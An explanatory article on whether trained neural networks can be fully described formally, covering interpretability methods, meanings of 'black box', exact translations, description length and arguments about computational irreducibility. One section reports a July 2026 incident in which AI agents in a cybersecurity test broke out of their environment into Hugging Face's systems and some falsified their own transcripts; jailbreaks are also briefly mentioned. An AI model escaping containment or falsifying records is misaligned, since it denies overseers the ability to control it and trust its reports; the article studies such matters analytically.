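# Whether trained neural networks can be fully described in formal terms, and how to govern systems whose internals are unknown

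## What a trained network is, and what is unknown about it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The results depend on a second set of numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called training, not a programmer, sets the weights using examples. Neural networks run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, image generators, and programs that predict protein structures. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, but nobody can fully describe the computation that a large network's weights carry out. Researchers disagree about whether anyone ever will, and in the meantime companies and governments have to decide how much to rely on these systems.

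### Neurons, layers and language models

The basic unit is the neuron. The name comes from biology, but the resemblance is loose, and a neuron in this sense is only a short formula. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. With three inputs x, three weights w and a bias b:

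output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.6, −1 and 0.8, and the bias is 0.1. The sum is 1.2 − 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the neuron's output is 0.7. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls to −0.3 and the output is 0. The second input pushes the output down, the other two push it up, and anyone can work out the result for any input by hand.

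A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs. Their outputs, called activations, become the inputs of the next layer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the first layers of an image network might respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each take 1,000 inputs needs a million weights, and large language models have billions or even trillions.

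A language model is a network that works on text. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers turn these lists into a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism brings information from earlier tokens into the calculation for the current one.

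### Grown, not built

The neuron above can also show how training works. Suppose its output should have been 1 instead of 0.7. Calculus gives the direction in which to change each weight and the bias to reduce the error. An algorithm called an optimiser then moves them all slightly in that direction, without anyone choosing the new values. If the measure of error is the squared difference and the step size is 0.01, the weights change from 0.6, −1 and 0.8 to 0.612, −0.994 and 0.803, the bias rises to 0.106, and the output rises to about 0.74.

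A language model is trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers start with random weights because they don't know how to choose good ones, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights over trillions of predictions. Further training on examples of helpful conversation turns the text predictor into a chatbot.

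This is why people in the field compare the work to gardening. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". In an ordinary program such as a food delivery app, the button for tipping the driver exists because somebody wrote code for it. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that engineers choose a language model's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms inside the model emerge from training, as a plant's exact shape emerges from water, sunlight and a trellis. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the same comparison in an interview for *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

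The comparison fails in one respect, because an engineer can print every number in a network but a gardener cannot list the contents of every cell in a tomato plant.

### What is known exactly, and what is not

More is known about trained networks than the phrase "nobody understands AI" suggests. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people must understand the mathematics of the architecture, the training method and the objective, since someone had to write all three as code. The trained weights are also known, as is every intermediate value the network computes in answering any given prompt. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain, with an electrode on each neuron. Whether the code and weights together are a complete description depends on what counts as a description.

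Researchers do not know what the values inside a trained network mean. One activation in a large model may be 0.7 on a recipe and 0 on a legal contract, and nothing in the model's file explains what the difference stands for. For most outputs, researchers also cannot say why the output follows from the input. Gyges gives the example of a poem about bees that a chatbot wrote on request. The request explains why the chatbot wrote a poem, and the training data explain why bees and clover can appear in it, but no one knows how the matrices of numbers produced these particular lines.

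The most important gap in practice is in predicting how a model will respond to new inputs. Anyone with the model can run a single prompt and see what happens, but nobody can run all possible prompts, and no known way of inspecting a large model's weights reliably predicts its responses to the rest. Amodei's example is the "jailbreak", wording that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. He says the only way to discover that one exists is to stumble on it by trying.

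Experiments on a network's internals can mislead researchers, even though they can overwrite chosen activations and watch what changes. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found strong evidence that a concept is located in one part of a model, and then altered the model's knowledge of that concept by changing a different part. In other cases, they switched off one component and others took over its function.

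Raw weights can sometimes be read directly, though. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network. Without tools, Astra identified the game the network played, Breakout, with 99% confidence. Astra also raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a good human researcher could do all of this. The game network's inputs correspond to squares of the playing area and have labels such as "agent", so three lines of code can draw a map that makes the game easy to guess. The language model had one specific fault, a tendency to get stuck in loops during long answers. These are good points, and they make the result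 less surprising but do not refute it. Recognising Breakout is much easier than stating how the network chooses each move.

### Features and circuits, and two kinds of method

Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse engineer them.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The 2020 article *Zoom In* proposed that features are directions in this space. In *Three Ideas and a Black Box* (2026), James Henry, a security engineer who studies language models, explains how to find such a direction. Henry writes pairs of passages that differ in a single concept. For credibility, one passage cites the 10 to 15 years that vaccine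 development takes, and the other appeals to common sense. Henry then runs both sets through the model, records the activations at the last token of each passage, and subtracts one set's average from the other's. According to Henry, the difference is the concept's vector, and a new passage's position along it measures how much of the concept the passage contains.

Such a measurement shows that the information is present in the activity. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

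A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a clear one in a small language model that researchers trained on Python code while forcing most of its weights to zero. In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit first records which kind opened the text. An attention step then skips the text in between and copies that record to the end, where the model predicts the matching mark. When the researchers removed the rest of the model, the circuit still worked, and when they deleted its few connections, the model failed. The known circuits in a large commercial model are rougher. Amodei describes one that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas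 activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It is useful evidence, but like any other output, it need not match the model's internal steps. Gyges cites a related mismatch in arithmetic. A model asked how it added two numbers describes carrying digits, as children learn to do, but researchers who examined the activations found a method that places numbers on a circle or helix and adds them by rotation.

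Black-box evaluation judges a system only from its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. A white-box method uses the system's weights or internal activity. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team makes the same distinction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). By this definition, a monitor that reads a chain of thought is a black-box tool.

### Three meanings of "black box"

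People also use the phrase "black box" more loosely, which led to a public disagreement at a university's "AI Day" in November 2026. The physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups fully understand how systems like GPT or Claude work. The options included computer scientists, mathematicians, employees of the big AI companies, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The answer slide read: "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" Henry, who was in the audience, gave a short talk the same day arguing that AI is not a black box. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) accepts that no one fully understands these systems but objects to calling them black boxes, because the phrase suggests that no one can look inside.

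Lack of access is one reason to call a system a black box. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees only the text they send and the text they get back. The developer can inspect the same model freely. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same with open-weight models such as Llama or Qwen, whose developers publish the weights.

Lack of understanding is a different problem from lack of access, and it affects the developer too. A researcher may have every weight and activation and still be unable to explain why the network gave a particular answer. This researcher needs better science, since more access would not help.

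Company secrecy is a third matter. A developer may know which data it used, how it trained the model and what its own tests found, but keep all of it private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to do so. Publishing the weights would not reveal all this information, since even white-box access typically leaves out the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put access to documents, data and internal test results under a separate term, "outside-the-box" access. A rule can require developers to disclose these now, without any advance in interpretability.

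Confusing these conditions can be convenient. *The Black Box Myth*, published by Cybernetic Forests, accuses the AI industry of turning a narrow technical unknown into a reason why nobody can properly regulate its products. This criticism is sound when a company withholds information it has. But *The Black Box Myth* goes too far in claiming that we know why models write what they write because we know it comes from the data. The data explain in general terms why a model can write about bees, but they don't allow anyone to predict its reply to an unfamiliar prompt.

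### Unread or unreadable

Shoshany's talk also drew on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Shoshany took this as proof that containment and monitoring do not work. Henry came to a different conclusion in a second reply, *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). The outside investigators, from Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Some agents had researched how to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers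 could not either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined what the model was computing.

This correction is fair but limited. Henry concedes that the model went unread partly because the tools are young, and quotes the judgement of Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long stretches. Henry's own probes detect concepts, not intentions. If the investigators had been able to inspect the model's internals, they might have learned which concepts were active at a given moment, but that is well short of learning why the agents went on. Henry also draws a comparison with biology, where scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. The comparison supports the view that a system can be open to inspection without being understood. It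 is also discouraging, because the worm's nervous system is very small.

The developers agree with Shoshany that nobody fully understands these models. In late 2025 Anthropic stated on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its interpretability research, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Gao and colleagues at OpenAI say something similar at the start of their technical paper on sparse circuits. This admission has a commercial drawback for the companies, even if one might suspect them of cultivating an air of mystery. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of some uses altogether, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

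The remaining disagreement is about how far understanding can go. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Henry doubts that perfect understanding is possible but wants to get as close as possible. Gyges suspects that the only correct explanation of a highly optimised system may be the whole system.

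## What would count as a complete formal description

Gyges suspects that the only correct explanation of a highly optimised network may be the whole network. This is hard to assess without first specifying what a description has to do. People who argue about "fully describing" a neural network often want different things, and at least five of these should be distinguished.

| Kind of description | What it has to provide | Large language models today |
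|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Every number set by training, and the program that uses them | Exists for every model |
| Exact translation | The same function, restated in algebra or logic | A theorem guarantees one for a single prediction |
| Short description | An exact statement much shorter than the weights | None known |
| Mechanistic description | The intermediate steps, in terms a person can follow | Fragments |
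| Specification | Properties that hold for every input in a stated range | Only simple ones, such as that the probabilities add up to 1 |

A network with two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) is small enough to have all five:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

When each input is 0 or 1, this network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. For inputs 1 and 0, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. For inputs 1 and 1, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 2 − 2 = 0.

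### The weights and the code

The three lines above contain all nine of the network's weights and biases, and they determine the output for every pair of inputs. A large language model's file and program likewise contain all its parameters and determine its output for every input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that the weights and the elementary operations together describe a network completely. They add that no one can say how a network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights and operations.

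*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) explains this gap using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries it out. For neural networks, researchers know essentially everything about the hardware level and far less about the other two. The paper also distinguishes a model from the system around it. A complete description of a chatbot also needs the code that picks each token and the code for any search tools or other models it uses.

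The blog post *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?* asks why researchers study individual components instead of the function itself if the weights already give the exact function. Some mathematicians do study the function directly, by rewriting it in a form that is easier to analyse.

### Exact translations

The XOR network's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, s = x₁ + x₂, so the rewritten version is short:

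y = 0 when s is below 0

y = s when s is between 0 and 1

y = 2 − s when s is above 1

This version shows that "XOR" describes the network only when both inputs are 0 or 1. The inputs 0.5 and 0.5 are equal, yet the output is 1, and the inputs 2 and 2 give −2.

Every network built from neurons of this type is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each region corresponds to one pattern of neurons being on or off. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a network with N hidden neurons therefore has at most 2ᴺ regions. The XOR network, with two hidden neurons, has only three of the four possible patterns, because h₂ cannot be on while h₁ is off.

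The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, as Telgarsky (2015) shows in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* with a construction that can be built from copies of the XOR network. If both inputs of one copy receive the same number x, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. This makes one tooth with two straight pieces. If that output is fed into a second copy, the second copy produces one tooth while the first copy's output climbs and another while it falls, for a total of two teeth and four pieces. Each further copy doubles the count, so thirty copies, with about 90 neurons, produce 2³⁰ pieces, more than a billion. To compute the same function, a network with a single hidden layer would need at least one neuron for every kink between pieces, according to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026).

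Trained networks seem to stay far below this limit. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the pieces along straight lines through the input space. Throughout training, the count stayed close to the number of neurons. They also showed that adding modest random noise to the weights of a sawtooth network removes most of its teeth. But each digit image has 784 pixels, so a line is a tiny sample of the input space, and even for these small networks, a full list of pieces would probably be too long to read.

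*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that transformers can be translated into logic if their numerical precision grows at most with the logarithm of the text's length. This is true even though transformers are not piecewise linear, since attention multiplies activations by one another. The translation uses first-order logic, which can state that something holds at some position in a text or at every position, and adds a "majority quantifier" to state that it holds at half or more of the positions.

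One of their examples describes texts with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It requires that at least half of the letters are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. The text aaaabbbb passes, aaabbbbb fails because it has too few a's, and baaaabbb fails because a b comes before an a. The sentence for XOR is simpler. For a text of two tokens, each 0 or 1, it is "some position holds a 0 and some position holds a 1".

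The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit of counting gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. It then uses an older result that such circuits match sentences in this logic. This translates transformers into sentences, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences in the logic match no transformer. The proof also fails once the model takes its own tokens as input, so it covers a single prediction but not a chain of thought, which is a long series of predictions.

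Neither translation makes a large network easier to understand. A list of pieces or a logical sentence has to carry the same information as the weights, and the procedures that produce them do not search for regularities. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that sentences could be easier to interpret than a network's internal modules, because each part of a sentence is a condition on the input text. That is true of the examples above, but a sentence that their proof derived from billions of weights would mostly spell out arithmetic on binary digits.

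### A much shorter description

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed language. A million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves, but the first million digits of pi do, because a short program can print them. Similarly, if a network has learned a regularity, a description that uses it may be much shorter than the network's weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that description length typically falls when a network suddenly switches during training from memorising its examples to handling new ones well.

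"The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is shorter than a list of a network's nine parameters, but it is true of only four pairs of inputs. Descriptions of networks are often short because they cover fewer cases.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that highly capable networks have short descriptions. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go, where a player who knows a few good rules would still gain a lot from learning more. Networks that deal with everyday objects are also hard to describe briefly, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled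 photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed versions were no easier to read. Researchers disagree about how irregular learned computations are.

The Go example has a gap, though, because a short, exact description of a Go network can exist in principle and still be useless for explaining a move. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game in 2017 purely by playing against itself. Its training code, the rules of Go and the random numbers it started from would regenerate its weights on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, and they take up far less space than the weights do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They think an explanation is a compression that helps someone understand.

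### Steps a person can follow

The XOR network is easy to describe mechanistically. The first hidden neuron adds the inputs, the second computes how far the total exceeds 1, and the output is the total minus twice the excess. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the second neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, and it then cancels the total.

This description is no shorter than the code, but it predicts what happens if someone changes the network's parts. Without h₂, the network should count the ones and output 2 when both inputs are 1, and it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between behavioural faithfulness, which means a description gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness, which means its intermediate steps also match the network's own. The four-row table for XOR has behavioural faithfulness on inputs of 0 and 1, but it contains no intermediate steps.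 Researchers also disagree about whether only one description can have explanatory faithfulness.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), many researchers assume that activations encode features, that layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms a person could understand, at least at some level.

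That last assumption might be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that a model relies on but no human could grasp "alien concepts". They conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant, but leave the argument for this to future work. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, explore the opposite possibility, that researchers might locate a representation, manipulate it and measure its effects, and still be unable to say what it represents. They argue that an idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. This is right for a continuous space, but a real network stores its activations with a limited number of digits, so every property of its states has some finite description, however long. As Pierucci and colleagues accept, experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use distinctions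 that people cannot grasp.

### Properties that hold for every input

A specification of the XOR network could include three properties: the output never exceeds 1, swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, and if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output. All three follow from the piecewise version in a line or two. It would be false to add that the output is never negative, though this looks equally plausible, because the output is negative when both inputs are 2.

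A specification can leave out most of what a network does and still be exactly what an engineer needs, and the engineer can write it before the network exists. Language models present two obstacles. Nobody has formally defined a property such as "never helps with a crime" in terms of tokens, and checking even a well-defined property on every input can take an enormous amount of computation.

### A lookup table, a worm and a microprocessor

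Consider a hypothetical program that answers every possible question by looking up the right answer in a table. For XOR, the table has four rows. For prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows, so nobody could build it, but it is a useful test case. "Find the row and read the answer" is a complete description of the mechanism that anyone can follow, but it is nearly worthless because everything interesting is in the entries. If the entries are sums of two numbers, "it adds" is a short, exact description of the program's behaviour but a false description of its mechanism, because the program only looks up stored sums.

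Henry's comparison of neural networks with the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is weaker than it looks, because biologists working from the worm's wiring diagram lack the equivalent of the weights. The diagram shows which of the 302 neurons connect to which, but not how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change the neurons' behaviour. The worm therefore provides little evidence about what researchers could do with complete information.

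*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) suggests artificial networks as a better test, because scientists know their connections, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history. It asks what it would mean to understand such a network. The answer is easy in some cases, such as a network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring keeps its activity within six dimensions, so that six numbers are enough to track the state of the whole network.

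Engineers have a description of a microprocessor at every level, from transistors to logic gates to the list of instructions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscientists' methods on one in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from 1970s and 1980s computers with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong and two other video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found that some were essential to only one game. Those transistors perform basic operations that the other games happened not to need, so the result doesn't show that they are specialized for a particular game. The methods found real patterns in the chip's activity but did not recover its design.

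The chip example shows that a failed analysis is poor evidence that no description exists. It is less encouraging about trained networks, because people designed the chip to have those levels and nobody designed a language model to have them.

### One network, all networks, one decision

All five kinds of description concern a particular trained network, whereas a theory of training is about networks in general. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging and call it "learning mechanics". They think the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, since anyone running the training can inspect the architecture, the data and the update rule. They expect the theory to predict overall quantities, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. One early success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If engineers scale a network's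 settings in a particular way as it gets wider, the best learning rate stays nearly the same, so they can find it on a narrow network with less compute and reuse it on a much wider one.

A theory of training could succeed completely without describing any individual network. For a network learning XOR, it might predict how fast the error falls from random initial weights, but not which hidden neuron in a given network ends up detecting that both inputs are on. Conversely, someone can choose an XOR network's weights by hand and describe the network fully without any theory of training.

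Simon and colleagues think learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability can support each other. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and hope learning mechanics can establish when common assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features are directions in activation space. Lillicrap and Kording put more emphasis on training. They think learning rules are, for now, what people understand best about neural networks, and they advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn. This is good advice for anyone who wants to build better networks, but it is not much use to someone who has to find out whether a particular model has a dangerous flaw.

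Explaining a single decision is a smaller task than describing a network. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) discusses LIME, a tool that estimates how much each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, contributed to one output. For example, LIME can show that an image program labelled a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the picture.

Explanations of this kind can be correct for some inputs and misleading about others. Raising either input to the XOR network raises its output when both inputs are near 0.2, but lowers it when both are near 0.9. Someone who took either explanation for a description of the whole network would predict the wrong direction in the other case.

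### Is it a mistake to look for rules?

Demichelis thinks the hope of a complete explanation rests on a confusion. Programmers turned to neural networks for tasks such as recognising cats because they could not write down the rules. According to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, people also learn to use the word "cat" from examples rather than by following a rule, since any rule for applying the word would need another rule for applying that rule. Because networks are trained on examples too, Demichelis concludes that the search for the rule by which a network distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs seems "doomed to failure".

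Demichelis also draws on a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a map as large as the empire it depicts. A map is useful only because it contains less than the territory, and the same must be true of an explanation of a model. Demichelis argues that partial interpretation is still possible, and that it would be unacceptable not to attempt it when these systems discriminate against people.

The argument about words does not carry over to a trained network. A network with fixed weights gives a definite output for every image, so its weights and code are an exact rule for what it will label "cat", even if no rule settles what deserves the name. A computer can apply that rule without a further one. Demichelis comes close to conceding this by allowing that someone could have a complete view of the calculations without understanding them. The map argument is also weak, because a description can be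 smaller than its object and lose nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an idealised pendulum, whose position at every moment follows from one equation and its starting conditions. Large networks may not have regularities that strong, but the argument from Borges's map cannot settle whether they do.

Demichelis is more convincing about what makes a label correct. The weights could show that a network relies on snow to identify wolves, but not that this is a mistake, because that depends on how people use the word "wolf". Engineers would have to decide what counts as a wolf before they could write a specification for a wolf detector.

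## Whether learned computations are too irregular to summarise

A trained network's weights fix its answer to every input, but the rule they define could be so irregular that nobody can summarise it. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that this is the normal result of training. His argument has four steps:

1. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone could understand it.
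2. Most of what works is computationally irreducible.
3. An irreducible computation has no shorter account than its own steps.
4. So nobody can give a "global human-level explanation" of a trained network.

A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome faster than running it. Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule produces each new row from the one before. Suppose a cell is black whenever it or one of its neighbours was black in the previous row. A pattern that starts with one black cell then has 2n + 1 black cells after n steps, so anyone can describe the millionth row without working out the others.

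Under another rule, called rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. With 1 for black, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, and the pattern soon looks random. Wolfram believes that the only way to get the millionth row is to compute all the earlier ones.

### Machines simple enough to draw

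Wolfram built learning systems whose every step can be shown in a picture, to see what training produces. One of them, a "rule array", works like a cellular automaton, except that each position in the grid can use either of two rules. The choices of rule correspond to a neural network's weights. Training repeatedly switches one randomly chosen position to the other rule and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

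One task was to make the pattern from a single black cell die out after exactly 50 steps. The method succeeded, and different runs found different solutions. A few were simple, but most were complicated patterns that happened to last 50 steps. Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand, with one copy of the second rule in the right place, but random mutation usually didn't find it. In a harder task, arrays learned a numerical function from examples after 50,000 attempted mutations, again without any mechanism he could identify.

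Wolfram also looked for arrays of AND and XOR operations that compute a single step of rule 30 for one cell. The smallest ones have no visible structure. An array he derived from the rule's formula is easy to follow, but it is considerably larger, even than those found by mutation. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The wall stands, but only the shapes of the stones explain its pattern.

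These experiments support the first step of the argument, since the search did not favour solutions that people can follow. They are much weaker evidence for the second step. Wolfram judges the arrays irreducible mostly because they look complicated, and he writes only that "we can expect" them to be. But an array can look complicated and still be easy to predict. The array for one step of rule 30 is tangled inside, yet it has only three inputs, so a table of the eight possible cases predicts its output immediately.

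### Markets, crystals and forests

The policy writer Dean Ball makes a related argument in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He thinks neural networks, like brains, evolution and crystals, are examples of the "spontaneous orders" that the economist Friedrich Hayek studied, systems such as markets that become organised without an organiser. In Ball's view, such systems are almost always inscrutable because they search a vast range of possibilities for what works and follow no plan. He therefore expects limits to how well any network can be explained, even one far simpler than today's, and warns against laws that demand perfect explanations. But he expects engineers to make these systems "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable".

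Crystals weaken Ball's argument because they have short descriptions even though nobody designed them. A chemist can describe the structure of a grain of salt by giving the positions of a few atoms and adding that the arrangement repeats in every direction. Training is also less like a market than Ball suggests, because the optimiser adjusts every weight to reduce one measure of error, whereas buyers and sellers have no common goal.

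Another version of the argument comes from biology. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far into the future without simulating the years in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for a forest, because many species interact and new conditions keep arising. If an advanced AI system and its surroundings are similarly complex, studying its internals will not reveal what it will do, and the most efficient way to find out is to run it.

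This is a fair point about an AI agent that deals with people and other programs, because its weights do not contain its environment. It is a weaker objection to describing the network itself. Ecologists can often explain a change that they could not have predicted. Unlike ecologists, researchers studying a network can also restart it from the same state as often as they like and change one thing each time.

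### One pass through a network is short

Irreducibility matters most for long processes, and a single prediction by a language model is fairly short. In an earlier essay on ChatGPT, Wolfram (2023) counted about 400 layers on the longest path through the model. The numbers pass through each layer once, and producing a token takes roughly one calculation for each of the 175 billion weights. If this computation has no shortcut, predicting the next token takes as much computation as running the model, which companies can do all day. Researchers lack a general statement about how the model behaves on prompts nobody has tried, and such a statement may exist even if there is no shortcut for any single prompt.

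The fixed depth removes only part of the difficulty. After only 400 steps, rule 30 produces a row of 801 cells with no obvious pattern. A model also uses the tokens it has already written as input, so it can carry out a much longer computation over a long chain of thought. Wolfram points out that each pass through this loop produces a visible token. Researchers can read these tokens, though the text may not match the model's internal steps.

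Wolfram's 2023 essay is hard to reconcile with his 2024 essay. In 2023 he argued that learning depends on finding regularities, so the more irreducible a computation is, the harder it is to learn. He concluded that writing an essay is "computationally shallower" than people had thought. He also expected researchers to discover "laws of language" that would let them do what ChatGPT does, but more directly and transparently. Both essays could be right if language follows simple laws and networks capture those laws in a messy way. Much of a model's behaviour would then have a short description even if its mechanism did not.

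In the 2024 essay, Wolfram also allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, such as the simple laws that describe a gas as a whole. But he doubts that a network's pockets will involve anything people care about.

Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to doubt that learned computations can be summarised. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and affected by its whole history. The neurons of a trained network are not interchangeable either, so averaging over them, as physicists do with a gas, may hide what matters. But interpretability researchers mostly look for specific mechanisms rather than averages, such as the circuit that matches quotation marks in Python code. They have already found simple algorithms in some small trained networks. Only experiments can show how much of a large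 network can be described this way.

### Random mutation is not gradient training

Wolfram trained his arrays by random mutation, a cruder method than the one used for real networks. It keeps every harmless change, so clutter accumulates. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights at once, and many researchers believe it favours simple functions. Simon and colleagues consider this preference an open problem, because researchers have described it precisely only in very specific settings.

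One of Wolfram's own results suggests that the search method matters. In another test on the lifetime task, he tried every possible single change at each step and made the best one. When he started from a uniform array, this method produced a solution he calls "mechanical". But the same method got stuck on the numerical function, and small neural networks he trained in the usual way also looked complicated. He inspected those networks mainly by plotting their internal values, so a more careful analysis might have found a mechanism.

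If training picks up whatever happens to work, separately trained networks should operate in unrelated ways, as the rule arrays did. Simon and colleagues collect evidence that they often don't. Image generators with quite different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. The internal representations of language models also become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. How strong this trend looks depends on how researchers measure similarity, and a shared solution could still be complicated. The evidence still counts against the idea that training chooses arbitrarily from a vast number of irregular programs.

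### Facts that do not follow from one another

A separate argument is that a network could have no short description even if its computation is not irreducible. It would then be like a telephone directory, which is long but quick to use. Rule 30 is the opposite case, since it can be stated in one sentence but takes a long time to run.

Lillicrap and Kording make this case by estimating how much people know. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, know far more than a few bits about each, and appear to know more than a megabyte about their own language. A system that can do everything people do should therefore be harder to compress than one that only plays Go. Wolfram similarly estimates that ChatGPT has nearly one weight for each word of its training text, which leaves little room for compression, although he thinks a much shorter representation probably exists.

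Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation whose own shortest program is clearly shorter than K(f) must be wrong for at least one input. If the explanation were right for every input, its program would also compute f, so K(f) would not be the shortest length.

The theorem is correct but is a weak argument against interpretability. It measures complexity by the shortest possible program, which may be far shorter than the weights. An explanation that fails on one input in a billion could also still be excellent. Rao also shows that explanations of a model's behaviour in a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model.

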